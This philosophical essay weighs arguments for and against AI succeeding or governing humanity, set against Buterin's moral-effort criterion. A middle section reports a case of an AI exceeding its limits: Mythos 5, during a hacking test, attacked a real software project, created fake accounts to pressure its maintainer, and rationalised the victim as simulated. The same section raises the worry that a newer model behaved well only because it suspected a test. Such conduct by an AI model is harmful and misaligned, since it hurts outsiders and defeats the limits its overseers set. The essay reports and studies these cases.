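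In March 2026, Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast. The notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* list avoiding concentrated power as one of d/acc's aims. Verdon also fears concentrated power, so the two men agree on more than one would expect from their slogans.

### Why some people want AI to succeed humanity

Successionists think that minds needn't be biological, and also that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) says the view doesn't seem common, but reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that humans could all disappear if something better replaced them. Teslo also quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that humans are a "bootloader", a small program that starts a computer and then lets the main system take over. Elon Musk first took an interest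 in AI partly to oppose the successionism of Google's co-founder Larry Page, but he has since called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

Some successionists argue mainly that nobody can prevent succession. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by reward), gave a talk called *AI Succession* in 2023 and set out his reasoning in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that no single authority speaks for humanity or can make everyone follow one plan, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that power will pass to AIs or to humans greatly enhanced by technology, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it.

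Other successionists claim that the replacement would make the world better. The philosopher Derek Shiller made this case in his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He starts from a principle that many parents and environmentalists would accept, that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He then supposes that people will be able to create artificial beings with any physical and mental traits they choose, including beings whose lives would go much better than human lives. Because the planet's resources are limited, whatever future humans used wouldn't be available to these beings. Shiller concludes that, if the supposition is right, people should bring about their own extinction and leave the resources to their replacements. The extinction movement would instead leave the Earth to wildlife.

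Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, cares more about what kind of beings succeed humanity than about how pleasant their lives are. By a "worthy successor" he means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that a person would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and forms of value that humans can't imagine. He doesn't support replacing humanity with just any AI. An unconscious machine that destroyed humanity and then did nothing interesting would fail his test.

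A more personal argument compares AIs with children. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would inherit human culture and then outgrow the people who made them. Parents pass on knowledge and values as well as genes, and Moravec thought machines could receive the knowledge and values without the genes. Parents hope their children will do better than they did, and don't usually feel defeated when they grow old and their children take over. Moravec thought people could feel the same way about their artificial descendants. Sutton also told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in what they achieve, or as strangers and be horrified.

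People can accept one of these arguments without the others. Someone might believe that succession is inevitable and be miserable about it. Shiller's argument doesn't require succession to be inevitable, because it is about what people should choose, and it would work just as well for beings that had nothing in common with their makers. Moravec's comparison depends on a connection between the two, since parents love their children for being their own, even if the neighbours' children are happier.

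### Living on without deciding

The argument about handing control to AI became much more public in November 2026. Teslo, a scientist and writer, described a conversation with someone building AI at one of the big companies, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he thought it was much better than everyone dying.

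Scott Alexander gave a more positive reason. He had described several versions of handover, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman", and Teslo thinks he favours the one called "God". If people build a godlike AI and are satisfied that it fully shares their values, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, so he suggests asking it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". On this view, people would only make things worse by overruling an AI that is wiser than they are and just as benevolent.

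Unlike succession, handover would leave humans alive, perhaps in great comfort, but they would no longer decide what happened to their civilisation. The man Teslo spoke to supported it largely because he feared human extinction. Handover is close to the future Buterin worried about, in which humans become pets, except that people would choose it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes it as handing over control "gently, and by choice", and would prefer billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

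Teslo objects that most of humanity hasn't consented to this, and that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards. If AI also did all the work, people might struggle to find ways to be useful to one another. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) gives a small example of that loss. A friend of Zhou's who had never speedrun *Pokémon Blue* asked Anthropic's AI, Claude, to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Zhou connects the feeling this produced with reading Musk on bootloaders and Alexander on godlike AI.

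It isn't clear how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, with more support inside the AI companies. The estimate is one newcomer's impression, not a survey result. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied in late November that he or the company supports handover. Williams doubts the denial because of Amodei's earlier writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. OpenAI also opposed handover in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) called excellent in *AI #197*.

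Mowshowitz (2026) opposes handover in *Being Against Handoverism*, but thinks every alternative he has seen for a world with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He knows of only one plan less doomed than handover, which is not to build superintelligence.

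## Where the views part

Anyone who opposes succession or handover has to explain what the world would lose by it. Buterin's moral-effort criterion provides an answer, since it ranks humans as the most valuable thing known. But this answer could fail if animals also try to be good, or if people do so much harm that their efforts hardly matter. And if an AI tried harder to be good than people do, the criterion would seem to rank the AI above them.

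### Whether animals try to be good

In the best-known experiment on animals helping each other, from 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues trapped a rat in a plastic tube and let its cagemate roam outside. Of 30 free rats, 23 learned to open the tube's door, compared with 5 of 40 in control conditions where no rat was trapped.

A later experiment, *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, shows how the test works. The tube is 25 cm long and has slits that let the rats smell, hear and touch each other. The door opens only from the outside. Each pair spends an hour a day in the arena for 12 days. If the free rat hasn't opened the door after 40 minutes, the experimenter opens it halfway, and the researchers don't count any escape after that.

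The free rat might be acting out of concern, but it might also want company or enjoy exploring the tube. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* describes how Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tested both alternatives. In one control, opening the door freed the trapped rat but left it further from its rescuer, and rats that had already learned to open the door kept doing so. In another, rats with no experience learned to open an empty tube, but they did it less often than rats with a trapped companion.

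Researchers still disagree about the motive. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a review of the field, favours concern, partly because rats given a drug that reduces anxiety release trapped partners less often, as would be expected if the partner's distress upsets them. But *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that rats that had practised freeing a trapped companion kept opening the box when it was empty, which looks more like habit. And if the tube doesn't distress the trapped rat, as the title of the replication suggests, there may be no distress for the free rat to relieve. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, found that rats opened the door faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube. So the other rat matters to them, but rats that wanted company would behave the same way.

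Even if the rat does act out of concern, many philosophers would deny that it acts morally, because it can't step back and ask whether its motive is a good one. Mark Rowlands disagrees in *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012). He argues that an animal can act for a moral reason if its emotion responds to something morally important, such as another animal's suffering, even if it never thinks about morality. Philosophers usually say that reflection matters because it gives people control over their motives. Rowlands replies that reflections are also things that happen in a person's mind, so if people don't automatically control their motives, they don't automatically control their reflections either. He calls animals that act for moral reasons moral subjects rather than moral agents, because he doesn't think they are responsible for what they do.

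If Rowlands is right, Buterin can't say that only humans ever act out of care for others, but his claim that humans are the brightest star allows other animals some of that care. Buterin's criterion also requires an effort to care about the good, and the rats show no sign of that. According to the review, they free familiar partners more readily than strangers, and nothing suggests that any rat has wondered whether strangers deserve the same help. Some people have asked that question about foreigners and animals, and have changed how they live because of the answer.

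### The animals people eat

Buterin concedes that farming animals is a moral catastrophe. According to figures from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, most of them chickens. That is about ten for every person alive. Fish are harder to count because fisheries record them by weight, but the researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that people caught between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019.

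Buterin hoped that meat made without animals might end this within a century, so three years of slow progress doesn't prove him wrong. In the mid-2020s, plant-based products made up only about 1% of retail meat sales in the United States. Singapore allowed the sale of cultivated meat, grown from animal cells, in 2020, and the United States followed in 2023, but companies have sold very little of it. Italy banned it in 2023, and Florida and Alabama banned it in 2024. Legislators there went beyond failing to make an effort and stopped other people from selling a product that might have spared animals.

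If cultivated meat succeeds, it may be because it gets cheaper than chicken. The people who spent years inventing it for the animals' sake would meet Buterin's criterion, but a shopper who bought it to save money wouldn't.

This makes it harder to call humanity "deeply good", though it doesn't undermine the claim that only humans try to be good. A man might sometimes make a sincere effort to be kind and also keep hundreds of animals in misery because he likes how they taste. He is capable of goodness, but few people who knew about the animals would call him deeply good.

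This matters for Buterin's hope that humans will spread to other planets, because they might take their factory farms with them. His question "compared to what?" doesn't help much here, because a world without people would still contain a great deal of wild animal suffering but would have no factory farms.

His best reply is that people can change, as they did when they abolished legal slavery after practising it for thousands of years. This gives reason for hope, but it can't show that the balance is already positive. The reply also makes the case for expansion depend on people correcting their worst practices before they spread them.

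### Whether an AI could make the effort

Anthropic is openly trying to build an AI that would meet something like Buterin's criterion. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they want Claude, the company's AI model, to be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent", and they care more about how it acts in real situations than about its moral theories. They also hope Claude will treat safety and ethics as ideals to strive for even where its conduct falls short of them, which is close to what Buterin praises in humans.

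One objection is that any such character would come from training, so the effort wouldn't really be Claude's. Askell and colleagues reply that people also get their characters from their nature and experiences. That seems right, since we don't dismiss a woman's honesty because her parents taught it. But the constitution's description of what Anthropic wants can't show that the training worked. Askell and colleagues worry that the training will fail, so they ask Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement for now.

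An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about how AI models behave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack did no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

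Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. To test whether this explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the incident without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer.

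After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. With an extra section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it treated a file of instructions for Claude in the project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

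This seems to count against the idea that Mythos 5 cared about the maintainer. Its behaviour changed a great deal in response to an instruction but not at all in response to information about the victim. But this doesn't show that the model never makes a moral effort. Plenty of people say that factory farming is wrong, then eat factory-farmed meat and make poor excuses for it. Buterin's criterion requires only that a being sometimes tries, so one kind of failure can't rule out an AI any more than it rules out people.

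Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the newer Opus 5.5 never did. Opus 5.5 might care more about outsiders, but it was also much more likely to suspect that its alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which explains the improvement. If Opus 5.5 behaved well only because it suspected a test, it wasn't making an earnest effort to be good.

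It would be better evidence if a model gave up on a task to protect someone when it had no reason to suspect a test. Even then, people would disagree about whether earnest effort requires conscious experience. Askell and colleagues say they don't know whether Claude has any moral status. Unlike a rat, which may feel concern but can't discuss ethics, a model can discuss ethics very well and may feel nothing.

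### Three readings of what makes humans valuable

If a future AI clearly cared about the good more than people do, whether it would be an acceptable successor would depend on why humans are valuable. Buterin's stated reason is moral effort. Someone else might value membership of the human species, or descent from humans, as in Moravec's comparison of AIs with children. Nearly all people today meet all three criteria, but another kind of mind might meet only some of them.

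| | Moral effort | Human species | Descent from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person today | Valuable | Valuable | Valuable |
| An uploaded person | Valuable if they still try to be good | Disputed, because they have no living human body | Valuable |
| An AI that cares about the good more than people do | More valuable than people | Not valuable on this ground | Valuable if people made it |
| An AI indifferent to the good | Not valuable on this ground | Not valuable on this ground | Valuable if people made it |

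The descent reading gives a strange result in the last row, because it favours an indifferent AI as much as a caring one. Moravec's comparison of AIs to children is attractive mainly because people imagine children who turn out well. Uploading, which Buterin includes in his plan for merging, is a problem for the species reading. If being human requires a living body, his plan might eventually leave no humans.

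Judging by moral effort handles both cases better, but it ranks the caring AI above people. Someone might object that an AI built to be good wouldn't need to make any effort. But that would mean valuing struggle itself, and it would be odd to prefer a person who barely resists cruelty to one who isn't tempted by it.

Ranking the AI higher doesn't by itself mean it should replace anyone. Buterin ranks humans above cats but doesn't want to get rid of cats. An AI that cared deeply about the good would be unlikely to kill people for their planet. But if resources were limited and people had to choose who would have the future, as Shiller supposes, the criterion alone would favour the AI. Anyone who would still refuse to give the AI the future needs another premise.

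### Reasons to refuse a better successor

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving humans special moral weight in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published after his death. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains and defends his argument. Williams starts from the idea that the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. Humans matter more to humans, and he thinks this needs no support from a cosmic ranking. People who instead base moral importance on qualities such as rationality or moral agency have to say why those qualities matter. If they matter because people care about them, the same reason applies to human beings. Williams thinks that calling the qualities simply better treats them as if they were "being cheered on by the universe".

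Bernard Williams imagines aliens who are smarter and better than humans, and who conclude that the universe would be better off without humanity. Someone who values only certain qualities might feel obliged to help the aliens. Williams thinks people could refuse out of loyalty to their species, much as a group might defend its culture against others who want to absorb it. He knows that people have used such loyalties to justify lies and violence, but he doesn't think this makes every loyalty of this kind wrong.

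The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that treating "it's a human being" as a reason could be a prejudice just like racism. Grau replies that the two have worked differently in practice. Racists who defend their views usually invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, while most people treat someone's being human as a reason that needs no further support. Grau accepts that this difference doesn't rule out prejudice. It shows only that the attitude is deeply held, and people can be deeply attached to something unjust.

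Loyalty gives people a reason to resist replacement even if they are no better than the AI, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to spare them. Loyalty is also an awkward addition to Buterin's argument, because Bernard Williams thinks qualities like moral effort have no special authority. Someone who accepts Williams's essay hardly needs the comparison with the cat and the Sun.

Self-government fits better with Buterin's hope that humans will keep their freedom and agency. On this view, people have a right to decide their own future even if an AI would make better decisions, just as a country can refuse to be a well-run colony and a patient can refuse a treatment that would help. That right rules out a successor that takes over without consent, but it's less clear whether people may choose to step aside. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the right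 to sell yourself into slavery, because the sale would end your freedom. A permanent handover is similar, and it would also bind people born after it was agreed. People could still choose to have no children, though, so self-government can't rule out every form of succession.

A third premise is that nobody can yet tell whether an AI really cares about the good, and people couldn't undo their own extinction if they turned out to be wrong. Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future with a good successor is worth *V* (more than 1), and a future with an indifferent successor is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is good, and let *d* be the share of the future's value that people lose by waiting until they can tell.

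Replacing humanity now has an expected value of *pV*. Waiting has an expected value of (1 − *d*)(*pV* + 1 − *p*), because people keep the human future if the AI turns out to be indifferent. Waiting is therefore better whenever

*V* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) / (*pd*)

Suppose people are 90% sure that the AI is good, and finding out would take a century of the billion years left before the Sun makes the Earth too hot. Then *d* is one in ten million, and waiting is better unless the successor's future would be over a million times as valuable as humanity's.

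This is the easiest premise to add to Buterin's argument, since someone who values only moral effort could accept it. Askell and colleagues take a similar approach on a smaller scale when they say humanity must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes" and promise Claude more autonomy as trust grows. But the premise supports waiting, and the argument would fail if people found a reliable test and an AI passed it. It also assumes waiting is safe. If a worse AI might take over during that century, people would lose much more by waiting.

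### From physics to values

Jezos and bayeslord, the founders of e/acc, would reject comparing moral effort with species and descent. They think people should simply follow the "will of the universe". David Hume complained in the 18th century that writers on morality often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how, and Jezos and bayeslord seem to do the same. Even if matter tends to arrange itself to use more free energy, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it do so.

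The Sun's brightening is also ordinary physics, but nobody thinks people have a duty to speed it up. A forest fire also turns a lot of free energy into heat very quickly. Anyone who says fires don't count because they destroy complex living things is valuing complexity or life, and needs a reason for that beyond the flow of energy. Bernard Williams's remark about qualities "cheered on by the universe" applies to e/acc almost literally.

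Verdon's "accelerate or die" is a better argument, because whatever people value has to survive. But that makes survival valuable only for the sake of what survives. A civilisation might outlast its rivals by giving up kindness, and someone who wanted it to last because it was kind would have lost what they cared about. An indifferent AI that captured the energy of a thousand stars would be a triumph by e/acc's measure, but by Buterin's it would be worth less than one person who gave up meat for the sake of the animals.
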